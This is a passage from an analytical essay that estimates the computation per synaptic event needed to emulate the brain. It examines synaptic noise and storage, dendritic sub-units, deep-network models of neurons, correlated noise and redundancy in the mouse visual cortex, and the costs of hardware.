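| 0.9 | 33% | 15% |

An error of 300% means that the synapse usually has no effect and occasionally has ten times its average effect.

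In real synapses, the release probability changes from one spike to the next. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter, September 23, 2019* (2019), the computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter said that it depends on how recently the synapse has received other spikes. A program could track this by storing an extra number or two for each synapse and updating them at each event. Pearlmutter wasn't sure how many operations this would add, but he expected few, since a synapse probably stores very little about its recent past. He thought 1 to 100 low-precision FLOP per event was about right, and 100 full-precision FLOP pessimistic. Changing release probabilities therefore raise the compute per event above 1 FLOP but probably leave it within Carlsmith's range.

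Most measurements come from rodents, and human synapses may be less noisy. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* describes synapses with large release zones and many vesicles in the deep layers of the human cortex. Both features should make these synapses more reliable.

### What a synapse stores and what a spike transmits

Although the effect of each spike is noisy, the size of a synapse can be precise. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) used electron-microscope images to reconstruct a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus. Most of its synapses sit on spines, small bulbs that stick out from the dendrite, and the volume of a spine's head correlates closely with the strength of its synapse. In a few places, one axon had formed two synapses on the same dendrite. Both had received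 the same spikes and belonged to the same neuron, so if the brain sets synaptic strength precisely according to history, the two should be the same size.

In 17 such pairs from three animals, the two spine heads were nearly the same size. The typical difference within a pair (measured as the standard deviation divided by the average) was 8.3%, while spine heads in general varied in volume by a factor of 60. Bartol's team then calculated how many sizes would fit into that range if an ideal observer could tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time. Each size has to be about 17% larger than the one before, which gives 26 sizes (1.17^26 ≈ 60), or 4.7 bits (2^4.7 ≈ 26).

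*Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data because the earlier method counted levels even in parts of the range where there were no spines. That method was also so sensitive to outliers that adding one very large spine would have raised the count from 26 to 39. The new method sorts the measured spines into bins as wide as the typical difference within a pair, which is now 12%, based on ten pairs. The result is 24 sizes, give or take about 5. A synapse would store 4.59 bits if every size were equally common, but it stores 4.1 given their actual frequencies.

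Other estimates are lower. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* (Samavat et al., 2022) found only 10 distinct sizes, or about 3 bits, in another set of synapses, even after stimulation that strengthens them. Carlsmith cites a 2013 paper by Lahiri and Ganguli that suggests some synapses may have as few as two distinguishable strengths.

*Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues, 2022) offers a possible reason for low estimates, based on synapses between pyramidal cells in the upper layers of a mouse's visual cortex. The size of these synapses looks like the sum of two parts, one that is either small or large and one that varies continuously. When a cell had two synapses on another cell, the small-or-large parts tended to match, but the continuous parts did not. If only the matching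 part records what the cells have learned, each synapse stores about 0.8 bits, given that 23% of the synapses are in the large state. The paired synapses were typically almost 50 micrometres apart, while those in the hippocampus were within a few micrometres of each other. Some of the close match in the hippocampus might therefore come from local conditions rather than from the spikes that both synapses received.

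Barrett and van Rossum (2008) calculated in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* that synapses with only a few levels of strength can store about as much as continuous ones, as long as each neuron has fewer than a certain number of synapses. Real neurons have roughly that number.

All these figures are for what a synapse stores, and a single spike reveals much less. Suppose a synapse is equally likely to have a release probability of 0.2 or 0.4, so that its strength stores 1 bit. Whether it releases transmitter after one spike gives only about 0.035 bits of information about which kind of synapse it is, because both kinds fail more often than they succeed. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many spikes it takes to average out the randomness of release until the error falls to 8.3%:

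| Release probability | Spikes needed | Time at 25 spikes per second | Time at 1 spike per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,306 | 52 seconds | 22 minutes |
| 0.2 | 581 | 23 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 0.5 | 145 | 6 seconds | 2.4 minutes |

These times are minimums, because the calculation leaves out other kinds of noise, such as random variation in how many receptors open. Chemical processes inside the spine can average signals over minutes or hours, which could explain how a noisy synapse reaches a precise size. But face recognition is too fast for the brain to average a synapse's signals over ten minutes.

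A spike's timing also carries information. In Harris and colleagues' example, a synapse with one release site transmits 6.8 bits per second at 4 spikes per second, or 1.7 bits per spike. That is far more information than a spike carries about the synapse's weight.

A program still has to do one addition per event, however little information each event carries. The estimates do justify simpler arithmetic, with weights of about 5 bits, or perhaps only 1, but Carlsmith's 8-bit operations already include most of that simplification.

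### Replacing many synapses with one number

Noise could justify a much larger saving if the brain uses many unreliable synapses to do the work of one reliable one. Suppose n synapses all carry the same value, and each has one release site with a release probability of 0.25. If a spike reaches them all and their failures are independent, the relative error of their total is √(3/n).

To reduce the error to 1/16, the brain needs 3 × 16², or 768, synapses. To reduce it to 1/256, it needs 3 × 256², or about 197,000. A computer can represent 16 levels with 4 bits and 256 levels with 8, so one small number in its memory could replace hundreds or even hundreds of thousands of synapses. Each extra bit of precision quadruples the number of synapses needed.

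This saving is available only if the synapses are copies of one weight. For example, two neurons could each have 768 equally strong synapses. In the first, all the synapses carry the same signal, so a program can replace them with one. In the second, each synapse carries a signal from a different part of a picture. The errors average out just as well in the second neuron, but the program can't merge its inputs without losing the picture. So the averaging out of noise over many synapses doesn't show that any of them are redundant.

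Unequal weights also make averaging less effective. According to the *DuBois-Reymond prize lecture 2024*, connections between pyramidal cells in the upper layers of the human cortex range in strength from 0.1 to 6 millivolts, with many weak connections and few strong ones. A neuron with 90 inputs of 0.1 millivolts and 10 of 6 millivolts would average out release noise only about as well as one with 13 equal inputs.

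The saving also depends on the task needing this much precision, which single neurons rarely seem to achieve. A neuron with 10,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second gets about 200 spikes in 20 milliseconds, roughly the time over which a spike's effect builds and fades. At a release probability of 0.25, the error in their total effect is about 12%, or 1/8. If each synapse receives only 0.1 spikes per second, the error is 39%. Inputs that fire in bursts can be more precise for a short time, and so can synapses with more release sites at any time. But on these figures, a typical neuron can't reach an error of 1/16 in 20 milliseconds, let alone 1/256. A program that matched the neuron's precision would need very few bits, so it shouldn't be credited with replacing the 197,000 synapses needed for 8-bit precision.

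### How many synapses join the same two neurons

Several synapses between the same two neurons would be the clearest case of copying, since every spike from the first neuron should reach all of them. If they have the same effect, a program can store their combined weight and do one addition instead of several.

Dorkenwald's team mapped 1,735 connections between pyramidal cells and found that 89.1% had only one synapse. Another 9.2% had two, and none had more than five. *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics* reports more synapses per connection in another layer of the mouse cortex. *The Formation of Multi-synaptic Connections* (Fauth, Wörgötter and Tetzlaff, 2015) cites measurements from several layers in which connected pairs most often share three to eight synapses. The highest counts come from cultured hippocampal tissue, described in *Recurrent synapses and circuits in the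 CA3 region of the hippocampus*.

| Connections | Synapses per connected pair | Additions left after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramidal cells in layer 2/3 of mouse visual cortex | 1.13 on average | 89% |
| Layer 4 of mouse cortex | 1.64 on average | 61% |
| Several cortical layers | 3 to 8 | 13% to 33% |
| Hippocampal cells in culture | 14 to 19 | 5% to 7% |

The first row is a lower bound, because two cells may also meet outside the block of tissue that Dorkenwald's team examined. The number in the last row is probably higher than in a living brain. Cells in culture connect to 30–60% of their possible partners, compared with 2–3% in a fresh slice of hippocampus. The high counts also come from light microscopy, which can't confirm that each apparent contact is a working synapse.

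Two neurons share far fewer than 768 synapses, and even eight synapses with a release probability of 0.25 leave an error of 61%. Merging the synapses between two neurons into one might reduce the computation per synaptic event by between about a tenth and seven-eighths, depending on how many synapses typically connect a pair. A much larger pool would have to consist of different neurons that carry the same signal.

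Some of this smaller saving may not be available either. A program can merge two synapses without loss only if their positions on the neuron don't matter. *Can Single Neurons Solve MNIST?* (2020) points out that artificial networks get much of their power from feeding the same input to many units, and suggests that repeated inputs to one neuron may be important too. If each branch of a dendrite processes its inputs separately, two synapses from the same axon could take part in different calculations.

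### Dendrites that do more than add

Dendrites do more than pass their inputs to the cell body. Their shape and electrical properties make nearby inputs affect each other, and channels in their membranes can produce spikes within the dendrites. One study that Carlsmith cites recorded, in living animals, 5 to 10 times as many spikes in dendrites as in cell bodies. Scientific American describes an experiment in which some dendrites began to represent a new location before the cell body did, as if they were doing their own calculations.

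Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons* reports that single compartments of dendrites in the human cortex can compute "exclusive or", meaning they respond to either of two inputs but not to both together. A unit that only adds excitatory inputs and compares the total with a threshold can't do this, because if each input crosses the threshold alone, both together will too.

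These abilities make neurons more powerful, but reproducing them can take little computation. A computer can calculate an exclusive or with one logical operation. In locusts, a neuron that helps the animal avoid collisions seems to use complicated processes in its dendrites and cell body to take logarithms, multiply and add. A program could do the same arithmetic directly.

Dario Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers, suggested a more general reason why dendrites might add little computation. Many dendritic operations amount to adding up a group of inputs and applying a non-linear function, such as a threshold, to the total. Because a dendrite is a branching tree, it can't have more of these functions than inputs.

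Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, allowing 1 FLOP for each addition and 10 for each non-linear function. A simple neuron that adds all its inputs and applies one function needs 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP. If the dendrites instead form ten sub-units with 100 inputs each, each sub-unit needs 100 FLOP for additions and 10 for its function, or 1,100 across all ten. The cell body needs another 10 FLOP to add the ten results and 10 for its own function, for a total of 1,120. This neuron can do more interesting things than the simple one with only 11% more computation. Even if every input had its own function, the total would be only about eleven times that of the simple neuron.

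A two-layer network of this kind can imitate a neuron quite well. In 2003, Poirazi and colleagues used one to predict the firing of a detailed model of a pyramidal cell. It explained 94% of the variation, compared with 82% for a single-layer network. Pearlmutter also found the tree argument plausible and expected dendrites to multiply the computation required by a small constant factor, but Shaul Druckmann, another neuroscientist Carlsmith consulted, was sceptical.

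The example assumes that all 1,000 inputs are active at once, which makes the extra functions look cheap. In the brain, spikes arrive one at a time. If each of the 1,000 synapses receives one spike per second, the neuron gets an average of one synaptic event per millisecond. If the program recalculates every sub-unit each millisecond, all that work counts towards a single event:

| What the program does | FLOP per synaptic event |
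|---|---|
| Adds the weight and nothing else | 1 |
| Adds the weight and checks each millisecond whether the neuron fires | 11 |
| Uses ten sub-units but recalculates only the one that received a spike | 22 |
| Recalculates all ten sub-units each millisecond | 121 |
| Recalculates 100 sub-units each millisecond | 1,111 |

At 0.1 spikes per second, the values in the rows with updates every millisecond would be about ten times as high, because the same computation would be divided among fewer events. Recalculating only the affected sub-unit takes much less computation, but it might miss dendritic spikes that continue to develop when no new input arrives.

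Carlsmith's separate allowance for deciding whether a neuron fires can cover much of this computation. Updating 100 sub-units every millisecond takes about 1.1 million FLOP/s per neuron, close to that allowance's upper limit of 1 million. For 1e11 neurons, the total is about 1e17 FLOP/s. Modeling dendrites with tens of sub-units therefore raises the low estimate considerably but keeps the total within his overall range.

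### A deep network that imitates one neuron

The strongest evidence that simulating a neuron takes much more computation comes from a 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues. They trained an artificial network to predict how a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex responds to its synaptic inputs. The network needed seven layers with 128 channels each, where a channel is roughly one unit applied repeatedly over time. It predicted spikes with millisecond precision and explained 94.6% of the variation in the cell body's voltage.

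Carlsmith calculates that this network performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions per simulated millisecond. That makes 2e10 FLOP/s for one neuron and 2e21 FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons. Dividing that total by 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events per second gives 2 million to 200 million FLOP per event, at least 20,000 times his high allowance.

Nearly all the difficulty came from one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, which responds to glutamate but lets through an amount of current that also depends on the local voltage. The effect of one input therefore depends on recent activity at nearby synapses, and it lasts a relatively long time. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA effect from the model cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

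This result shows that NMDA receptors make a neuron harder to predict, but the number of multiplications in the seven-layer network is a poor guide to how much computation it takes to simulate a neuron. The network's first layer applies 128 sets of weights to each of 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps, which takes 5.7 million multiplications every millisecond. If each input spikes once per second, only about one is active in any given millisecond, so a program that processed only the spikes could cut the first layer's work about a thousandfold. The other six layers would still need 3.4 million multiplications per millisecond, so the whole network would take roughly a third as much computation as before.

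Simulating the cell's electrical behaviour directly might well take less computation than running the network that imitates it. A Hodgkin–Huxley model, which represents the neuron as one electrical compartment, takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s. A hypothetical neuron with 1,000 such compartments would take 1.2e9 FLOP/s, about a seventeenth of what the network uses. Even if extra types of channel made each compartment need ten times as much computation, the simulation would still need less than the network. Beniaguev and colleagues regard their network as an upper limit and think a much smaller one may exist.

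Much smaller models have imitated other neurons with some success. In 2018, Ujfalussy and colleagues tried to predict the voltage of a detailed model of an upper-layer cortical pyramidal cell. They summed the cell's inputs and applied one non-linear function, which gave more than 90% accuracy with realistic inputs. Izhikevich's simplified neuron model needs only 13 FLOP per millisecond and can reproduce many known firing patterns, but it doesn't represent dendrites. Neither result shows that a simple model would work for the layer 5 cell.

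Noise is another reason to expect that less computation would be enough. Beniaguev and colleagues used the seven-layer network to predict individual spikes to the nearest millisecond, but a real neuron often responds differently when the same stimulus is repeated. In a large simulation by Izhikevich and Edelman, changing one spike out of millions completely reorganised the simulated activity within half a second. Brains continue to work despite much larger disturbances, so they probably don't depend on the exact timing of most spikes. A program that only had to stay within a neuron's natural variation could ignore some of the detail that the seven-layer network was meant to capture. However, some of what looks like random variation may come from inputs that experimenters can't see, and precise timing clearly matters in some sensory systems.

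Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021) suggests thinking of many neurons as deep networks with five to eight layers. But a system that is hard to predict may not be able to do much useful computation. As Carlsmith points out, a hurricane can't do everything a supercomputer can, even though it may take a supercomputer to predict one.

The findings on dendrites give good reason to allow more than 1 FLOP per synaptic event. About ten sub-units would raise the figure to roughly 20 to 120 FLOPs, depending on how often the program updates them, and a hundred could raise it to about 1,000. The figure of millions depends on one imitation of one computer model, and several likely changes would reduce the computation it needs. As a direct test, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a living layer 5 neuron a task that normally takes a deep network, such as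 recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that simple models leave out something important, but Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single neuron could learn such a task.

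## How much neurons repeat one another

Merging the synapses that join the same two neurons saves relatively little computation, so a large saving from redundancy would have to come from different neurons that carry the same signal. Neuroscientists measure this overlap by recording many neurons at once while an animal looks at simple patterns. They disagree about how much overlap there is, and a program can't always use it to reduce the number of operations.

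### Averaging when noise is shared

If neurons fluctuate independently, the error in their average response shrinks with the square root of their number, so the average of 100 neurons has a tenth of the error of a single neuron. If they fluctuate together, they share part of the error, which averaging can't remove.

Suppose N neurons respond to a stimulus in the same way, with equal amounts of noise, and every pair has a noise correlation of c. (A correlation of 0 means the two fluctuate independently, and 1 means they fluctuate identically.) The group is then as precise as this many independent neurons:

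effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)c)

With c = 0.1, 100 neurons count as 100/10.9, or about 9, and 1,000 count as about 10. The effective number never exceeds 1/c, however large the group is.

| Noise correlation | 100 neurons count as | 1,000 neurons count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.06 | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.12 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994) measured the correlation of 0.12 in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance* by recording pairs of neurons in a motion-sensitive part of the monkey visual cortex. They wanted to explain why a single neuron could often detect small changes in a stimulus about as well as a trained observer, who should have done far better if the brain averaged over thousands of independent neurons. Even a correlation this small limits the benefit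 of averaging, so that an unlimited pool of neurons still has about a third of the error of one neuron (1/√8.3).

If the same were true throughout the brain, a program could replace thousands of neurons with about eight. But the result assumes that all the neurons respond alike. It also depends heavily on the correlation between them, and later measurements in the cortex range from about 0.2 down to 0.01 or even zero.

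### Neurons that respond differently

Suppose half of a group of neurons fire more when a line tilts clockwise and the other half fire less. A fluctuation shared by the whole group changes both halves equally, so if a later stage subtracts one half's total from the other's, the fluctuation cancels while the effects of the tilt add up. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, 1,000 such neurons are as informative as 1,111 independent ones, compared with about 10 if they all responded to the tilt in the same direction.

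Real neurons fall between these extremes, because pairs with similar responses tend to share more noise. If the correlation is 0.1 within each half and 0.05 between the halves, the 1,000 neurons count as about 39 independent ones, and adding more neurons would never raise that above 40. The redundancy is still large, but only about a quarter of what the simple formula implies.

*The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations* (2021), a review, cites recordings from the retina and the cortex in which particular patterns of shared noise improve the coding of a stimulus. In *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026) show that a neuron can add information even if it does not respond to the stimulus. If its noise has a correlation of 0.8 with the noise of a responsive neuron, a later stage can use it to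 estimate and subtract some of that neuron's noise. By their formula, the pair carries 2.8 times as much information as the responsive neuron alone. Deleting the unresponsive neuron because it seems useless would therefore lose nearly two-thirds of the pair's information.

### Noise that looks like a change in the stimulus

Some shared noise can't be subtracted. Suppose random activity in the eye makes a vertical line look tilted by one degree. Every neuron in the visual cortex that receives this signal responds as it would to a line that really is tilted by one degree, so comparing those neurons can't reveal the mistake.

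Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, call noise of this kind differential correlations. They argue that it is the only kind that stops information from growing as a population gets larger. The information in the population is

I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀)

Here I₀ is the Fisher information the neurons would carry without this noise, and ε is the noise's variance. Higher Fisher information means smaller changes in the stimulus are detectable, and the smallest detectable change is roughly 1/√I. If ε is 0.01, raising I₀ from 100 to 1,000 raises I from 50 to 91, but raising I₀ to 10,000 raises I only to 99. The limit on I is 1/ε, which is 100 in this example.

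Moreno-Bote and colleagues also found that reducing correlations doesn't necessarily increase information, because most of the correlation may be harmless. They expect the harmful part to be very small and hard to find among larger fluctuations. We therefore can't infer how redundant the neurons are from an average correlation of 0.12.

The visual cortex has many more neurons than the pathway that supplies it. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* points out that a network can't hold more information about a stimulus than it receives, so a large population fed by a small one must be highly redundant. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* adds that the cortex inherits its input's noise along with the signal. A computing estimate depends on how many cortical neurons it takes to reach the limit set by their input.

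### Recordings from thousands of neurons

Rumyantsev, Lecoq and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental bounds on the fidelity of sensory cortical coding*, built a microscope to record many neurons at once in the mouse visual cortex. They recorded 1,031 to 2,191 cells in each of five mice while the animals watched stripes tilted 30 degrees to one side or the other. The average noise correlation between pairs of cells was 0.06. Among the most active cells, it was about twice as high for pairs with similar responses as for pairs with different ones.

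The team tested how well a program could tell the two patterns apart using different numbers of cells. When they shuffled the trials separately for each cell, which removes shared noise, information grew in proportion to the number of cells. In the unshuffled data, it levelled off at around 1,000 cells, and a curve with the same shape as Moreno-Bote's formula fitted well. On their figures, information reaches half its limit at about 400 to 750 cells, and the whole population carries as much as 400 to 750 independent cells would. The simple formula with a correlation of 0.06 would have given 17 independent cells.

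The largest pattern of shared noise was about ten times bigger than any other, but it hardly affected the program's accuracy because it didn't resemble a change in the stimulus. The accuracy was limited by a much smaller pattern. In five other mice that watched stripes tilted by 6 degrees, Rumyantsev and colleagues estimated that the neurons' activity was just enough to distinguish tilts of 2.4 degrees to either side. The researchers had predicted 2.3 degrees from behavioural tests of the animals' eyesight. They thought such close agreement was probably a coincidence, but they did think that noise in the visual cortex helps limit what a mouse can see.

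A smaller study, *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, also found that shared noise reduced the information in hundreds of neurons in the mouse visual cortex. It inferred differential correlations from how the information grew with the number of neurons.

Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021) reached a very different conclusion in *High precision coding in visual cortex*, with up to 50,000 mouse neurons. They used regression to find the best weight for each neuron, then added up the weighted responses. Using the total from about 20,000 neurons, they could distinguish a 45-degree pattern from a 46-degree one on 95% of new trials. The smallest difference they could reliably detect was 0.35 degrees using the primary visual cortex, the first visual area of the cortex, and 0.37 degrees using higher visual areas. Mice in a behavioural experiment could distinguish only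 patterns that differed by about 29 degrees or more.

Stringer and colleagues concluded that later stages of the mouse's brain, rather than noise in the visual cortex, limit its performance. The two teams used different patterns and compared the neurons with different behavioural tests, so their figures aren't directly comparable. In *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups*, Marius Pachitariu, one of Stringer's co-authors, told Janelia that recording more neurons with more stimuli lets researchers measure finer differences.

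Moosavi and colleagues reanalysed data from five of Stringer's mice, with 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each. They measured how each pattern of noise grew as they included more neurons, and how closely it resembled the effect of a change in the stimulus. In the mouse they describe in most detail, information grew roughly as the square root of the number of neurons (N^0.52), with no sign of a limit. After they corrected for the limited number of trials, their average results imply somewhat faster growth, about N^0.7, with a wide margin of error.

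Moosavi and colleagues also explain why earlier studies might have found a limit that wasn't there. Rumyantsev's team had reduced the activity of all the recorded cells to five dimensions before measuring the information, because keeping more only seemed to add noise. When Moosavi and colleagues applied the same method to simulated neurons whose information grows without limit, the measured information still leveled off. They add that a good fit to Moreno-Bote's formula is weak evidence of a limit, because a curve that levels off can fit a limited range of data even when the information keeps growing.

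The competing results have very different consequences for adding or removing neurons:

| How information grows | With 10,000 neurons, compared with 1,000 | With 100,000 neurons, compared with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 10 times | 100 times |
| N^0.52, as in Moosavi and colleagues | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| Levels off, with half the limit at 500 neurons | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| Same tuning, correlation of 0.1 throughout | 1.01 times | 1.01 times |

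Moosavi and colleagues' criticism of the earlier method is convincing, but unlimited growth in information is an extrapolation from about 20,000 neurons. The growth must stop somewhere, because the cortex can't have more information about the pattern than the eye sends it. The mice were also only watching, and Moosavi and colleagues acknowledge that noise may behave differently when an animal is doing something. The recordings support a good deal of redundancy whether or not these limits matter. If information grows as N^0.52, removing 99% of the neurons would leave about 9% of the information and make the smallest detectable difference in angle only 3.3 times as large.

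### How many patterns the activity contains

Another measure of overlap is dimensionality, the number of separate patterns that combine to make up a population's activity. If the activity of all the neurons in a group always rises and falls together, it has one dimension. If the activity of a million neurons had only sixteen dimensions, a program might be able to track sixteen numbers instead of a million.

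Manley, Demas and colleagues recorded about one million neurons across the mouse cortex in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling* (2024). Sixteen dimensions, all related to the animal's behaviour, accounted for half of the variation in activity, but the number of dimensions kept increasing as they included more neurons. The additional patterns involved cells scattered across the whole cortex and had no immediate connection to the mouse's behaviour. Rockefeller University, in *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*, attributes the earlier impression that a few signals capture most of the brain's activity to technical limitations.

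Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues seem to contradict this in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* (2026). They analysed more than 8,000 neurons from the mouse visual cortex, recorded in 26 sessions of 125 to 520 neurons each, and extrapolated to larger recordings. By their measure, dimensionality levels off within a few thousand neurons, at a value at least in the hundreds. They checked the extrapolation on recordings of up to 10,000 neurons in another part of the cortex, where it worked well.

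Their measure, the participation ratio, gives more weight to patterns that account for more of the variation:

D = N / (1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²))

Here v is how much the neurons differ in variability, m is the average covariance between pairs of neurons, and s is how widely the covariances vary from pair to pair. All three are relative to the average neuron's variance. The formula resembles the one for the effective number of neurons, but it uses squares, so weak correlations reduce the result much less. If v and m are zero and s is 0.05, the limit is 1/0.05², or 400 dimensions. By comparison, an average correlation of 0.05 among neurons that all respond alike would limit their effective number to 20, however many there were. In the mouse data, the spread of the covariances limited the dimensionality much more than their average did.

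The two results can both be true. Suppose sixteen equally large patterns account for half of a population's variation, and 10,000 equally small ones account for the rest. The participation ratio is about 64, and it would still be about 64 with 100,000 small patterns. Dahmen and colleagues point out that measures that simply count significant patterns, as Manley and colleagues' does, may not level off as one records more neurons. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* reports that in larval zebrafish, too, the participation ratio levels off.

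Whether a program could ignore the small patterns depends on what they do. *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* warns that raw dimensionality also rises with the number of neurons when the neurons are only independently noisy. According to Moosavi and colleagues, the dimensions that Manley's team counted are reliable, which makes pure noise an unlikely explanation, but nobody has shown that the brain uses them. The small patterns may still matter a lot. In a photograph, the fine detail that makes the text on a sign readable accounts for very little of the variation in brightness, most of which comes from a few broad patterns of light and dark.

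Human brain scans give some reason to think small patterns matter. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports structure in people's responses to images at every scale from tens of centimetres down to 1.8 millimetres, the finest the scanner could measure. People who saw the same images shared some of this structure. But a region 1.8 millimetres across contains so many neurons that the scans can't show how much each one adds.

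### Mice that notice a few neurons

If thousands of neurons carry the same signal, activating a few of them should make little difference. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* describes an experiment that used light to activate chosen neurons in the mouse cortex. Mice could detect the activation of as few as about 14 neurons, which fired about ten spikes each, or 140 in total. An earlier experiment with a less precise method found a threshold of about 60 neurons and 300 spikes.

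This result is evidence that the brain can respond to activity in a small number of neurons. It is weaker evidence about how many neurons a task needs. The 14 neurons could activate a larger group by affecting their neighbours, and the mice only had to notice that something had happened, which requires less information than representing a detailed scene.

Recordings from monkeys show that the brain can have few neurons active at a time and still need many. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* found that only about 0.5% of the recorded neurons responded strongly to any one natural image. These small groups still carried enough information to distinguish complex scenes. Different images activate different groups, so neurons that are quiet for one image may be essential for others. A program can skip the quiet neurons while it processes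 an image. However, Carlsmith's estimate already includes much of this reduction in computation, because it is based on spike counts and low average firing rates.

### Three meanings of redundancy

Neurons can repeat one another because the brain averages out noise, needs backups for cells that die, or computes the same feature in many places. These reasons have different consequences for a computer.

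The argument from noisy neurons depends on redundant copies that average out noise. If 100 neurons respond alike, have independent noise, and affect later stages only through their average, one accurate number on a chip can replace them all.

A chip also doesn't need backup neurons, because a computer can restore a failed part's data from a saved copy. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes quotes a comment that brains have far more connections than they need partly because neurons are noisy and sometimes die. But protecting against cell death doesn't take many copies. If one cell in ten died over a lifetime and three cells carried each signal, only one signal in a thousand would lose all three. The same copies could also average out noise, so dividing a compute estimate once for noise and again for cell death could count the same saving twice.

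Neurons that detect the same feature in different places don't repeat each other's work. In Byrnes's edge-detector example, a convolutional network saves memory by sharing one set of weights across all positions, but it still has to do the multiplications at each position, because one may contain an edge and the next may not.

A program could cut its multiplications to a quarter by checking only every second position in each direction, but it might miss small details. This saving would come from giving up some of the brain's resolution rather than from removing copies, so it would be acceptable only for tasks that don't need the detail.

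These kinds of overlap are hard to tell apart in the recordings. When a mouse looks at stripes that cover much of its field of view, neurons that respond to different positions all carry information about the same angle, so they look like copies. In a natural scene, the edges at those positions have different angles, so the same neurons carry different information.

### Turning overlap into fewer operations

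Even when neurons are copies of one another, merging 100 of them into one may cut computation by less than a factor of 100. Suppose 100 neurons carry the same quantity, each fires once per second, and all of them connect to the same target neuron. The target receives 100 synaptic events per second, which takes 100 additions per second at Carlsmith's low allowance of one addition per event. A program could instead store the quantity as one number, but it would have to update the target as that number changed. Each update would take two operations, multiplying the number by a weight and adding the result, so updating every 20 milliseconds would also take 100 operations per second. The program would need far less memory for weights but do no fewer operations.

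The saving depends on how fast the quantity changes and how much the neurons fire:

| Neurons carrying the quantity | Spikes per second from each | Updates per second in the program | Additions for the spikes | Operations after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 1 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 2 |

Merging redundant neurons helps most when the group is large or the quantity it represents changes slowly. At the lowest firing rates, merging can increase the number of operations, because sending a signal with ten spikes a second already takes few operations. Merging would also remove fewer operations if a target connects to only some of the copies. This fits Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate that a model of the average activity of neurons or groups needs 1e15 FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range rather than below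 it.

Merging the 100 neurons into a single unit saves additions on the input side only when the neurons share inputs or when their inputs are copies that the program can also merge. If each neuron receives different inputs, the single unit may need all of them, and the program would still have to add them up.

### Why one task overstates the overlap

Every experiment described here on information in the mouse visual cortex measured how well neurons distinguish the angles of striped patterns. In Rumyantsev's experiment, the answer was always one of two angles, so it contained at most one bit. A task like this makes almost any large population of neurons look redundant. A program can decide whether a photograph shows day or night from the average brightness of perhaps a few dozen pixels. Nearly all the other pixels are redundant for that decision, but not for recognising a face or reading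 a sign.

If 1,000 neurons are enough to judge the angle of an edge at one position, judging the angles at 1,000 positions independently might take up to a million. Judging colour, motion and depth could also take different neurons. The tests can show that a million neurons are more than enough for one of these judgements, but not that 1,000 would be enough for all of them.

Neurons that look like spare copies when a pattern is clear may be necessary when it is faint or brief. Sriram, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination*, found that high-contrast patterns shown for longer produced reliable responses in single neurons of the mouse visual cortex. When the patterns were barely visible, very few neurons responded and no single neuron reliably indicated the pattern's angle, but performance improved quickly as more neurons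 were combined.

Surya Ganguli, a co-author of the 2020 study, told Medical Xpress (2020) that a device that sends sensory signals to the brain might need only about 1,000 neuron-like elements, because more might not improve performance. That is a reasonable inference for a device with a narrow purpose, but it doesn't show that 1,000 elements could do everything the visual cortex does. There is even less reason to apply the same ratio to parts of the brain that handle language or planning, where nobody has done a comparable experiment.

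The mouse recordings suggest that a program could drop nine-tenths of the neurons and do only slightly worse at detecting one angle in a large, clear pattern. With N^0.52 scaling, the smallest detectable difference would be about 1.8 times as large, still far smaller than the mouse's behaviour requires. Across the whole brain, a program could plausibly use a few times fewer operations wherever large groups of similar neurons carry slowly changing quantities. The recordings don't support a general 100-fold saving, but they can't rule it out, because the experiments haven't measured how much of the neurons' activity an animal needs for everything it does.

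## What the same work costs on silicon

A program that does a tenth of the brain's operations may still need as much hardware or energy as one that does them all. Chips perform some operations far faster than others, and they use a lot of time and energy fetching the numbers they work on. A synapse stores and uses its weight in the same place, but most computers keep the weights in memory chips and do the arithmetic on a processor. The limited bandwidth between the two slows the calculation, a problem engineers call the von Neumann bottleneck.

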